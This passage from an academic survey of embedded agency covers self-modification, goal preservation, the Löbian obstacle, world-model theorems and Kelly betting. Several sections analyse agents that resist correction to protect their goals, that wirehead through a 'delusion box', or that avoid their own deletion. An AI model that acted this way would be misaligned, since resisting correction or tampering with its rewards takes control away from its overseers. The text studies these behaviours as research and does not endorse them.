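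As an illustration, a robot has five working days ahead of it and the goal of repairing clocks. Each day it can try to repair a clock, which succeeds 60% of the time, or polish one, which always succeeds. It scores 1 for each clock repaired and nothing for polishing. The evening before, it discovers a command that would replace this hard goal with an easy one, a score of 1 for each clock polished. With no discounting, the three kinds of robot value the offer as follows:

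| Robot | Value of keeping the repair goal | Value of taking the polishing goal | Choice | Average number of clocks repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 3 | 5 | Takes it | 0 |
| Ignorant | 3 | 3 | Either | 3 if it refuses, 0 if it accepts |
| Realistic | 3 | 0 | Refuses | 3 |

The hedonistic robot expects five days of easy success. The ignorant robot expects to go on repairing clocks whatever happens to its goal, so it has no reason to accept or refuse. The realistic robot predicts that it would spend the week polishing, which is worth nothing by its current standard.

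If the robot instead began with the polishing goal and could switch to repairing, both versions would refuse. The hedonistic version would refuse because 5 is more than 3, and the realistic version because switching would leave it polishing no clocks instead of five. An observer who sees an agent protect its goal therefore can't tell whether the agent is realistic or hedonistic with an easy goal.

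Everitt and colleagues proved the general versions. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to adopt a utility function that gives every possible history the maximum score. In their example, a chess-playing program uses a bug in its text interface to set its own utility to 1 forever. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may wreck its own circuits by accident. Designers who think of the agent as standing outside the world will typically build this kind. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts does as well as the original would have in every situation that actually arises. This is because a successor that would do worse after some possible percept has a lower expected value, and an optimal agent doesn't choose a lower-value option.

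Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that at least one optimal policy leaves the utility function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal policy is harmless in this sense, however the agent breaks ties. They call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, because the definition already requires the agent to maximize its present utility given what its future selves will do. The theorem is most useful for its results on the other two agents, which are coherent at every moment but can still end up doing nothing their designers wanted.

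### Reasons to give up a goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This is a fair objection to the claim that changing goals is irrational in itself. It doesn't apply to the realistic robot, which still has the repair goal when it considers the command and can see that running the command would leave three fewer clocks repaired. The robot's reason to keep its goal does depend on a further premise, that it now maximizes a quantity that depends on the distant future, because an agent that cares only about the present step has no such reason.

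Everitt and colleagues also assume that percepts don't depend on the changes the agent makes to itself. They describe this as mainly a technical assumption, but the result relies heavily on it. Suppose a polish manufacturer offers to have four clocks repaired if the robot runs the command. The realistic robot can now get four clocks repaired by giving up its goal and only three by keeping it, so its current goal leads it to run the command.

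Omohundro knew of such exceptions and said they arise because utility functions exist physically in the world. In one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, a system adds to its utility function a desire for revenge even when revenge harms the system itself, and shows the result to its rivals, who then leave it alone. His later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds a poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that accepts new goals containing some of its old ones to avoid destruction. He considers these cases rare and artificial. But an agent whose code others can read and pay to change could face such offers regularly, even if they are rare for an agent that nobody can inspect.

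Whether an agent protects its goal also depends on what the goal is. A realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist correction, and one that is supposed to learn its values may rewrite itself to stop learning. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to construct goals that give an agent no incentive to prevent updates to them, and extends this requirement to any agents the original agent creates. An agent with such a goal can be perfectly coherent, so coherence alone doesn't make an agent protect its goal.

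Small mistakes matter more than any of this suggests. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose choices at the outset fall short of the best possible value by at most ε. If it can rewrite itself, the expected loss at step t, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as

ε / γ^(t−1),

up to the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most an agent can ever get is 10, and by step 67 it may lose all of it. The agent discounts what happens at step 67 to about a thousandth of its value, so a successor that will be useless from then on costs it less than 0.01 today, which is within its margin of error. A similar agent that couldn't modify itself would never lose more than 0.01.

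Small errors in an agent's beliefs, goals or discount factor don't build up in this way, because an agent that optimizes perfectly never adopts a successor it expects to do worse, even if its expectations are slightly wrong. For example, if its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2 at γ = 0.9, however long it runs. These are all worst cases, and nobody has shown that a typical agent would come near them. Still, they mean the realistic agent's safety doesn't automatically extend to an agent that is almost as good.

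Edits that help at first can also make later correction harder. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) reports a result by Wang and colleagues on agents that change their own learning machinery. If such edits let the range of hypotheses the agent can consider grow without limit, what it learns from a finite amount of feedback may no longer generalize to new cases.

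### When the environment does the rewriting

In Everitt's model, only the agent can alter the agent. Orseau and Ring removed this protection in stages. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) found that an agent becomes mortal once it can change its own code, because it can turn itself into something that no longer optimizes its utility. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau) then let the environment read and write the code too, and gave the agent a "delusion box" that lets it replace its inputs with whatever it likes.

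An agent that maximizes reward will use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, it starts using the box once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence, which is two thirds when r is one half. Everitt's theorem does not rule this out, because the agent's utility function stays the same and only the percepts it evaluates are false.

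Once the agent has secured its reward, the only remaining threat is a change to its own code. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the environment can replace that code only with the code of a simpleton that always sets its reward to zero. The optimal reward-maximizer then behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its original code. Its utility function includes only rewards, not survival, but the agent's own condition is now part of the outcome space because every reward depends on it.

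Avoiding deletion can also stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes a survival-seeking agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it never takes the action again, so it can't find out whether the action would still get its code deleted.

Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* leaves the agent's code alone and lets the environment overwrite everything the agent remembers. Suppose the agent has two buttons. The environment records which button the agent presses on the second turn, and from then on gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the other one. Whenever the agent gets no reward, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same state, so it presses the same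 button forever and gets no reward. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin gets an average reward of one half per turn.

More generally, an agent that presses the left button with probability p on every turn earns 2p(1 − p) on average, which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. The agent needs true randomness, because a pseudorandom number generator must store its place in the sequence, and the environment erases that along with everything else.

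In ordinary decision theory, an agent never needs to toss a coin, because a lottery between two acts is worth the average of their values, which can't be more than the value of the better act. This reasoning fails in the two-button environment because each payment depends on two choices the agent made in the same state of memory. The agent can still rank whole policies, including random ones, by expected utility, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still holds. But it can no longer carry out the best policy by picking the single best act on each turn.

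Orseau and Ring also asked whether an agent could detect the tampering. It can prove that a memory is false if the memory contains an action it would never have taken, but an environment that can predict the agent will not forge such an action. They argue, without a full proof, that some environments can forge a reward-maximizer's memories infinitely often without being detected, even if the agent has a reliable clock. An agent that acts only to gain knowledge is harder to fool because its behaviour stays unpredictable. An environment can deceive it only a finite number of times before it can detect the forgeries.

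### Proving that a successor is safe

The realistic agent knew exactly how each successor would behave, but a real agent would have to work this out by studying a program at least as complicated as itself. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) describe a model in which the environment performs all of the agent's computations, so the agent's next version is part of what happens next. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, adapted this model and asked when an agent could prove that a rewrite is safe.

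Their agent has a safe default action and a capable but not fully trusted component called the suggester. The suggester may propose another action if it supplies a formal proof that this action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't. Anyone who believes that the proof system proves only truths can conclude that this agent does at least as well as the default.

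Suppose that the suggester proposes a successor of the same design, using the same proof system. The agent can easily prove that the successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof that doing so is at least as good. To conclude that departing really will be at least as good, the agent needs the general principle that whatever its own system proves is true. Löb's theorem, which also caused trouble for the agent choosing between five and ten dollars, rules out proving that principle. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can prove that its proof of a statement would be correct only if it already proves the statement itself. An agent that had to settle every future decision in advance would have little use for a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013, and it became known as the Löbian obstacle.

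Adding the missing trust as an extra axiom makes the system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show what goes wrong with an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. On each turn, the agent can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, on the next turn it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. It reasons this way on every turn and never presses the button. An agent that uses only the standard axioms of set theory can't complete this argument, so it presses the button at once. The obstacle that blocks safe rewrites also prevents this mistake, so any solution has to allow safe rewrites without allowing the mistake.

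Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In the first, the agent starts with a strong proof system, say number 7, which has an axiom stating that everything system 6 proves is true. System 6 has the same axiom about system 5, and so on down to system 0, which is ordinary set theory. Each rewrite moves the agent down one level, so it can justify only seven. The second solution uses an endless sequence of systems, found earlier by Fallenstein, in which each can prove that the next is right about a limited class of claims. These are claims that a condition a computer can check, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", holds at every time t. If utility is a discounted sum over time and a computer can calculate each term, "this action is at least as good as the default" can take that form, and the agent can then justify any number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares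 still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows that the same paradoxes remain if the agent may treat a proof that a claim is provable as a proof of the claim when it acts. The problem extends beyond mathematical proofs. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics of knowledge and belief that become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this.

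A more promising approach is to require something weaker than proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a reasoner that makes revisable estimates could trust itself without running into Löb's theorem, and logical inductors do learn to trust their future prices. But replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough by itself. Fallenstein and Soares mention an earlier system that did this and ran into the button problem in almost the same form.

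### The agent, its successors and the chain

In practice, designers of self-improving programs do without proof. The Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps, and it faces the Löbian obstacle directly. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with experiments. Coding agents edit their own code, the system tests each new version on programming tasks, and an archive keeps earlier versions as starting points for further changes. *Hyperagents* (2026) also allows changes to the procedure that proposes the changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a score for a whole lineage. A version can therefore be worth keeping for its descendants, and selection acts on families of programs as well as on individual ones.

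Omohundro's argument concerns an agent that makes this selection itself, and for such an agent, repairing its preferences can conflict with protecting its goal. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that an AI capable of improving itself has reason to fear a more capable successor, much as humans do. Suppose that an exploitable preference makes the clock robot lose one repaired clock a year, out of about 156. If removing the preference carried a 1% chance of turning the robot into a polisher, the robot would lose more than 1.5 clocks a year on average from that risk. The realistic robot would keep its flaw, because it values its goal and can't be sure that a repaired version would share it.

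An agent that builds successors also doesn't need each of them to be coherent. Everitt's theorem covers only situations that arise, so a realistic agent loses nothing by building a successor with absurd preferences about situations it will never meet. Nor is it enough for each successor to be coherent. A series of versions can each have a coherent utility function and still pay to end up where they started, like the woman who paid to move between the city and the country.

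The pressure towards coherence therefore applies to the whole chain of versions, and only to the extent that the same standard applies to every version. An agent's present utility function can provide that standard if the agent predicts its successors correctly, optimizes almost without error, and nobody else edits it or rewards it for changing. Under those conditions, Omohundro is right that the agent will protect its goals. When they don't hold, each version may still have a reason to repair itself by its own standard, but that standard can change from one version to the next.

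## A controller that must model a world containing itself

The clock-repairing robot kept its goal because it could predict what it would do if the goal changed. Many researchers think no agent can do well at difficult tasks without such predictions. If they are right, a process that selects for success also selects for a world model. The best-known argument for this view comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) presented a theorem that they believed showed that anyone designing a controller must use a model, and that a brain must model its environment to keep its owner alive.

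### The hunter who never fires

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a regulator responds to events in a system, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at pheasants. The bird's angle of flight and the wind are events in the system, the hunter's movements are the response, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator minimizes this entropy.

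To prove the theorem, suppose that a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another from the same system state. Shifting some probability to whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less varied, so this regulator can't be optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome from each state. If it varies its response to a state without changing the outcome, a simpler regulator could always use one of those responses. So the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model. They acknowledge that other optimal regulators are not models, and describe them as unnecessarily complex.

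This is much weaker than the claim in the title. A hunter who never fires always misses, so his outcomes have zero entropy. He also responds to every pheasant in the same way, and a constant response is a function of the bird's flight. By these definitions he is an optimal regulator and a model of the pheasants. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) likewise objects that a policy of taking the same action in every state would qualify. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) concludes that the theorem and a related principle in control theory define an internal model too loosely to provide any evidence that agents need one.

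The theorem also assumes that the regulator observes the system's whole state and that its responses don't affect how often each state occurs. Conant and Ashby allow these frequencies to drift slowly, in which case the regulator's model must change with them. They don't consider frequencies that change in response to the regulator, as when pheasants learn to avoid a hunter.

### A memory that has to hold the odds

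*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) repaired the result in two steps. The first step let the regulator see only some evidence about the system, and had it maximize expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. The evidence then affects the regulator's best choice only through the posterior, the probability of each state of the system given that evidence. The simplest optimal regulator therefore responds in the same way to any two pieces of evidence that give the same posterior. It behaves as if it had calculated the posterior and thrown the evidence away, though it may not do this internally.

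Wentworth wasn't sure that this would also hold for entropy, where the best response to one piece of evidence can depend on the responses to others. He compared this dependence to a problem of embedded agency. Suppose a heating system can bring a room to 18 or 20 degrees on cold days and to 20 or 22 degrees on warm days. If the sole goal is a constant temperature, 20 degrees is the best choice for cold days only if the system also chooses 20 on warm days.

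Harwood (2025) proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result still holds. With everything else fixed, shifting probability from one response to another moves the distribution of outcomes along a straight line, and entropy on such a line is lowest at one end. The regulator therefore never gains by randomizing, even though its choices depend on one another. Harwood also points out that these theorems describe only a regulator's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure.

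Wentworth's second step does concern the inside of the regulator, which now gets its information in two batches and has to remember something from the first until the second arrives. Suppose a greenhouse controller reads its instruments at dusk and decides at midnight whether to heat. Frost would destroy plants worth $100, so it should heat if the probability of frost times $100 is more than the heating would cost. If heating always costs $30, the controller needs to remember only whether the probability is above 0.3. But if it learns the cost only at midnight, and the cost can be anything up to $100, it has to remember the probability itself. Probabilities of 0.41 and 0.42, for example, call for different decisions when heating costs $41.50. If the controller has to use as little memory as possible, it should store only the probability of frost.

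Wentworth's general theorem applies to a regulator that decides optimally, must store information until it decides, and stores as little as possible. It also requires that, depending on the information that arrives later, the regulator may face enough different problems that any difference in the posterior matters to at least one of them. Wentworth proved that what such a regulator stores must correspond exactly to the posterior, though the encoding can vary. The theorem thus establishes something about internal structure, but it assumes perfect decisions and perfectly economical memory.

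It also assumes that the stored record doesn't influence the system. Suppose a gardener reads the controller's record and leaves the door open whenever it shows a low risk of frost damage. The risk then depends on the record, just as Alice's chance of promotion depended on her own estimate of it.

### Reading the world off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues require the agent to be competent rather than perfect. Their environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). They define a world model as an approximation of all these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

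The agent receives goals made up of steps. A maintenance robot, for instance, may have to either carry out a fixed series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest alternative. An agent is competent to depth n with failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

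Richens and colleagues show how to work out the probabilities from such an agent's choices alone. Suppose the robot can press a machine's starter, which works with an unknown probability P. Someone gives it the goal of pressing the starter 100 times and having the machine either start at most r times or start more than r times, and its first action commits it to one alternative. When r is low, a good robot bets on "more than r". As r rises, it switches to "at most r" near the median number of starts. If it switches at 30, P is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the whole model, with an error for each probability of at most

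√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5, the choices of a flawless agent competent to depth 101 reveal P to within 0.07. The choices of an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveal P just as precisely if the agent is competent to depth 1,001. The proof needs this competence only on the starter-type tests.

Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the next step, we can infer nothing about the size of the probabilities from its policy. Such an agent can know which action is best without knowing how good it is.

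In one experiment, agents were trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee covered none of them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

A coherence theorem such as Savage's also assigns an agent beliefs, but in a different sense. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to fit a utility function and a set of beliefs to an agent that acts purely at random, and that the fit wouldn't show that the agent had learned anything. Their own theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities.

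The breadth of an agent's goals matters as well as their depth, because an optimal policy for a single goal reveals very little of a complete world model. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated that an optimal policy for any single non-constant reward gives n log₂ m bits of information about a world with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a complete model of a world that size contains 1,900 independent probabilities.

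*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the world's state. It also explains why the tests require less skill than they seem to. The agent only has to judge at the start which alternative is more likely. After that, it can meet the goal as well as any other agent by moving at random, because it has no deadline and a random walk eventually reaches every state. A penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

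An agent that can't see the whole state can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because the goals refer to the true states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. The theorem is therefore mostly about forecasting. An agent that forecasts accurately obviously has information about what it forecasts, so the informative part of the result is how accurate the forecasts must be for a given level of success.

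### How much low regret proves

Nayebi makes the connection with forecasting explicit by reducing every test to a bet. Suppose that option L succeeds with probability u_L and option R with probability u_R, and that the agent picks the worse option with probability w. Its normalized regret, the share of the best possible success rate that it gives up, is

δ = w × |u_L − u_R| / max(u_L, u_R).

If two options succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the regret is 0.4/0.7, or 0.571, times the probability of choosing the wrong one. An agent with at most 5% regret therefore chooses wrongly at most 0.05/0.571 = 8.75% of the time. At that rate it succeeds 66.5% of the time, which is 95% of the best possible 70%. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, choosing wrongly every time gives a regret below 4%, so an agent can have under 5% regret without being able to tell the options apart. Low regret is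 evidence of that ability only when the options' probabilities of success differ clearly.

This lets Nayebi replace competence at every test with low regret on average. If a gap as wide as 0.7 to 0.3 counts as clear, the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most about

1.53/√n + 1.75 × (average regret),

where n is the number of tries in each test, plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. With 5% average regret, the second part is 0.0875 however long the tests are. The limit that Richens and colleagues proved does shrink to zero as goals get deeper, because they assume some competence at every goal. An agent with a good average can be badly wrong about a few transitions.

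The recovered model predicts what an action will do, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose one lamp lights at random, whatever the position of its switch. A hidden coin toss controls a second lamp, which lights on heads if its switch is up and on tails if its switch is down. Both lamps light half the time in either position. If both are lit now, the first would also have lit with its switch in the other position, but the second would have stayed dark. Nayebi uses a pair of models like these to prove that even perfect performance on the tests doesn't determine the answers to such questions.

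For agents that see only part of the world, Nayebi uses bets about future observations. In each test, the agent is given a series of actions and answers yes or no to whether the observations that follow will fit a certain pattern. The actions then take place. An optimal agent gives the same answer whether it thinks the pattern has a 60% or a 90% chance, so these bets alone don't reveal its probabilities. Letting it choose between betting on the pattern and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning does reveal them, if the choice is offered with many different lotteries. The varying price of heating made the greenhouse controller remember a probability in the same way. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05.

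The same reasoning gives a lower bound on memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but a pattern has a 0.7 chance after one and a 0.3 chance after the other. An agent that remembers both histories identically must bet the same way after each. Its probabilities of choosing wrongly in the two cases add up to 1, so its average regret is at least half of 0.571, or about 29%. An agent with much lower regret must remember which history it had. As Nayebi stresses, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations when the difference never matters for its tasks.

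### When the world reacts

Richens and Cifuentes both assume that the environment is stationary, meaning its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Nayebi's theorem for fully observed worlds makes the same two assumptions, and Nayebi's results for partly observed worlds assume that the agent's report has no effect on the environment. All three assumptions are natural for an agent outside its environment, but an embedded agent can break each of them.

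Suppose the engineer tires of the maintenance robot's alarms and becomes less likely to come with each one. The probability that an alarm brings him now depends on how often the robot has called, so there is no single probability to recover. Including the engineer's patience in the environment's state makes the environment stationary again. If his patience returns every weekend, the theorems apply to this enlarged environment, and a competent robot must have information about its own effect on him. If it never returns, the robot can't get back to earlier states, so the reachability assumption fails.

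Another of Nayebi's results helps when a changing world keeps returning to the same few conditions, or regimes. If the tests come from several of these regimes and the right bet depends on the regime, an agent with low regret must have a memory that tracks which regime it is in. The robot would then have to remember whether the engineer is in a good mood, provided its tasks include enough calls in both moods.

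Reports cause a different problem. Suppose the robot bets on whether the engineer will come, and the engineer can read the bet. If the robot bets that he'll come, he comes 70% of the time, and if it bets that he won't, he comes 30% of the time. Both bets then win with probability 0.7, so the robot has no regret whichever it makes, and its choices carry no information about the engineer. The formula for regret is still correct, but the rest of the argument requires the two success rates to add up to 1, and here they add up to 1.4.

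Nayebi defends the assumption by arguing that any agent can privately commit to one of two plans before it acts, without changing its environment. An embedded agent may not be able to do this, because its commitment is a physical state that others might read. In the fully observed theorems, the agent's first action serves as the report. That action may move the agent, but this has no lasting effect on the odds as long as the environment is stationary and the agent can always return.

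An agent that has been destroyed cannot return to an earlier state. Suppose each press of the starter has a probability d of causing an explosion that destroys the robot. In the usual test, the robot chooses between 100 presses with at most r explosions and 100 presses with more than r. Both options require all 100 presses, so an explosion can happen only on the last one. If r is 1 or more, "more than r" is impossible whatever d is. If r is 0, the options have probabilities of (1 − d)¹⁰⁰ and (1 − d)⁹⁹ × d, and the first is higher whenever d is below one half. An optimal robot therefore makes the same choices whether the risk of an explosion is 1% or 40%, and increasing the number of presses doesn't change this.

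A different test would reveal the risk by offering the robot a choice between a bet that it survives one press and a lottery with a known chance of winning, as in Nayebi's bets about observations. To choose well across many such lotteries, the robot would need information about d. The original proof fails because it depends on repetition, but its conclusion can still hold if the agent is also competent at choices it makes only once. The robot couldn't learn d from its own explosions, although a designer or evolution could build the information in.

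Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death may help explain why animals have world models, since an animal that might not survive a failed attempt has to succeed the first time. This is plausible, but their theorem doesn't support it as it stands, because the theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true if the agent can die.

The agent's own body causes no difficulty as long as any damage is reversible. A flat battery that the robot can always recharge is an ordinary state, and a competent robot must have information about how its actions drain it. A burnt-out motor that nobody can replace is like the explosion. The state also can't include the machinery that chooses the robot's actions. P(s′|s, a) needs a value for every action in every state, but a complete description of a deterministic robot's machinery would leave it only one possible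 action. (The joint learners of self and world described earlier avoid this by predicting their own actions too, though they must give every action some probability.)

### A thermostat and a shivering animal

A reader of Harwood's essay objected that a thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature without modelling or learning anything. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) answer this kind of objection with a theorem that does not require that the environment is stationary or that the agent can recover from every state.

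In this setup, the agent and environment are two coupled deterministic machines that run in steps. The agent's internal state determines its action. The environment changes in response and returns a sensor reading. That reading and the agent's current state determine the agent's next state. An observer chooses a "good set" of combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a regulating set, which the pair never leaves once inside.

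For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater off at 24 degrees or above, turns it on at 20 or below, and otherwise leaves it alone. The good set consists of all combinations with a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. If the room starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, it warms to 24, cools to 20 and repeats this cycle forever. The combinations it passes through, "on" with 20 to 23 degrees and "off" with 21 to 24, form a regulating set.

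The observer can now interpret each state of the thermostat as a belief. "On" means "the room is between 20 and 23 degrees", and "off" means "the room is between 21 and 24 degrees". Suppose the thermostat is on and the next reading is neither hot nor cold. A person with the same belief, who knew that the room had warmed by one degree, would conclude that it was now between 21 and 23, since 24 would have registered as hot. The thermostat stays on, so its belief is still "between 20 and 23", which is vaguer than the person's conclusion but consistent with it. Virgo and colleagues let an agent lose information in this way, but it may never rule out a state that its earlier belief and the latest reading leave open.

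They prove that the pair never leaves a collection of combinations exactly when the corresponding beliefs update consistently in this sense. So every good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment, updating them as readings come in, and always believing that its goal is met. The proof is easy because the beliefs are the regulating set, grouped by the agent's state.

The good set can also concern the agent itself. Suppose an animal has to keep its body temperature between 36 and 38 degrees. An hour of freezing air lowers its temperature by one degree, an hour of shivering raises it by one, and mild air changes nothing. The animal rests at 37 degrees and shivers at 36. If it begins at rest in mild air, its temperature stays at 36 or 37 degrees through any sequence of mild and freezing hours. A blizzard lowers its temperature by two degrees an hour and would take it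 below 36 whatever the animal did.

The good set here depends only on the state of the animal's body, but a regulating set must also exclude any weather that will end in a blizzard. The observer can interpret the shivering animal as believing the air is freezing and the resting animal as believing the air is mild, and must interpret both as believing no blizzard is coming. So an agent that regulates only itself can still have a model of its surroundings.

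This theorem applies well to embedded agents. The environment's state can include the engineer's declining patience, since the theorem doesn't require that patience to recover. The agent's "action" can include everything about it that others can read, even its whole internal state. Destruction is a set of agent states outside the good set. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a good set containing all the states in which the system still exists might capture biologists' idea of self-maintenance. The main technical limit is that the theorem leaves out chance, and they say that extending it to random environments is not straightforward.

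The drawback is that the observer has to choose where the agent ends and the environment begins, what counts as good, and which regulating set to use. The thermostat's largest regulating set pairs "on" with 19 to 24 degrees and "off" with 20 to 25. An observer who uses this set will assign the same device different beliefs, and nothing in the device shows which are correct. The choice of good set matters even more. If the good set contains every combination, every system is a good regulator that believes only that anything is possible. Shah's twitching creature was a perfect maximizer for much the same reason.

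The model may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and so can have only one belief, which may be complicated but never changes. At the other extreme is a detective whose beliefs depend on what she finds. The theorem applies to both, but it doesn't establish how closely an agent's states follow its environment. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building a model.

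### Two meanings of "has a world model"

When Richens and Nayebi say that an agent has a model of its environment, they mean that someone who knows the agent's goals and choices, but not its environment, could calculate how the environment works. Virgo and colleagues mean that someone who already knows how the environment works could use that knowledge to interpret the agent's states.

The thermostat has a model only in Virgo's sense. It would follow the same rules in a small room that warms quickly and a large one that warms slowly, so nobody could tell from its rules which room it is in. If it could regulate both, Virgo's theorem would give a model of each. It also can't take on new goals, so nobody can give it the tests that Richens and Nayebi rely on.

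Neither meaning implies that the agent uses its model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. They also describe a variant for agents that choose nearly as well as their own picture of the world allows. The same method then recovers that picture, whether or not it is accurate. This is closer to what people usually mean by a belief, but it assumes that the agent has such a picture. Nayebi's memory theorem does constrain what is inside the agent, by showing which histories its memory must distinguish. Wentworth's theorem specifies exactly what the memory must hold, but it assumes an optimal agent with no spare memory.

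The requirement that an embedded agent have an accurate model is strongest where the agent can try things repeatedly and undo their effects, including on the repairable parts of its own body. Where its actions are irreversible or others respond to its plans, success in repeated tests does not prove that it has such a model. Virgo's theorem still applies there, but how much we can learn about the agent from it depends on whether the observer had independent reasons for drawing the agent's boundary and assigning its goal.

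## A gambler whose bets move the market

An accurate model of the world helps an agent only if the agent acts on it sensibly. Suppose a gambler knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a casino pays her two dollars for each dollar she stakes on heads if she wins, and nothing if she loses. She can bet on as many tosses as she likes and reinvest her winnings.

If she stakes everything on every toss, her average wealth grows by 20% a toss and reaches 6.19 times its starting value after ten. But she goes broke unless all ten tosses land heads, so that average comes entirely from an outcome that happens about six times in a thousand and multiplies her money by 1,024.

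Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, looked for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, W wins and L losses multiply her wealth by (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L, in whatever order they come. About 60% of the tosses in a long run are wins, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per toss by

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

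g(f) is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. So she should stake 20% of her wealth each time, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. Since g(0.2) is about 0.0201, her wealth typically grows by about 2% a toss. The value of g is 0.0150 if she stakes 10% and −0.0024 if she stakes 40%, so at 40% she would slowly lose her money even though every bet is in her favour.

Kelly proved that a gambler who uses this fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who uses a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The proof assumes that the tosses are independent, that the casino offers the same odds however much she stakes, that she can stake any fraction of her wealth, and that she can reinvest her winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His gains then add up instead of multiplying, and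 he gets ahead by putting the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return each week.

The logarithm appears because gains multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. As Kelly pointed out, it has nothing to do with how the gambler values money. His theorem is directly about selection because it compares gamblers by how much money they end up with, whereas a money pump shows only that a trader loses by her own standards. The theorem also needs no dealer who seeks out exploitable traders, and it distinguishes between gamblers who are equally coherent. The gambler who stakes everything obeys all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, with a utility equal to her money, and is almost certain to go broke.

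### Fast growth and the gambler's own goals

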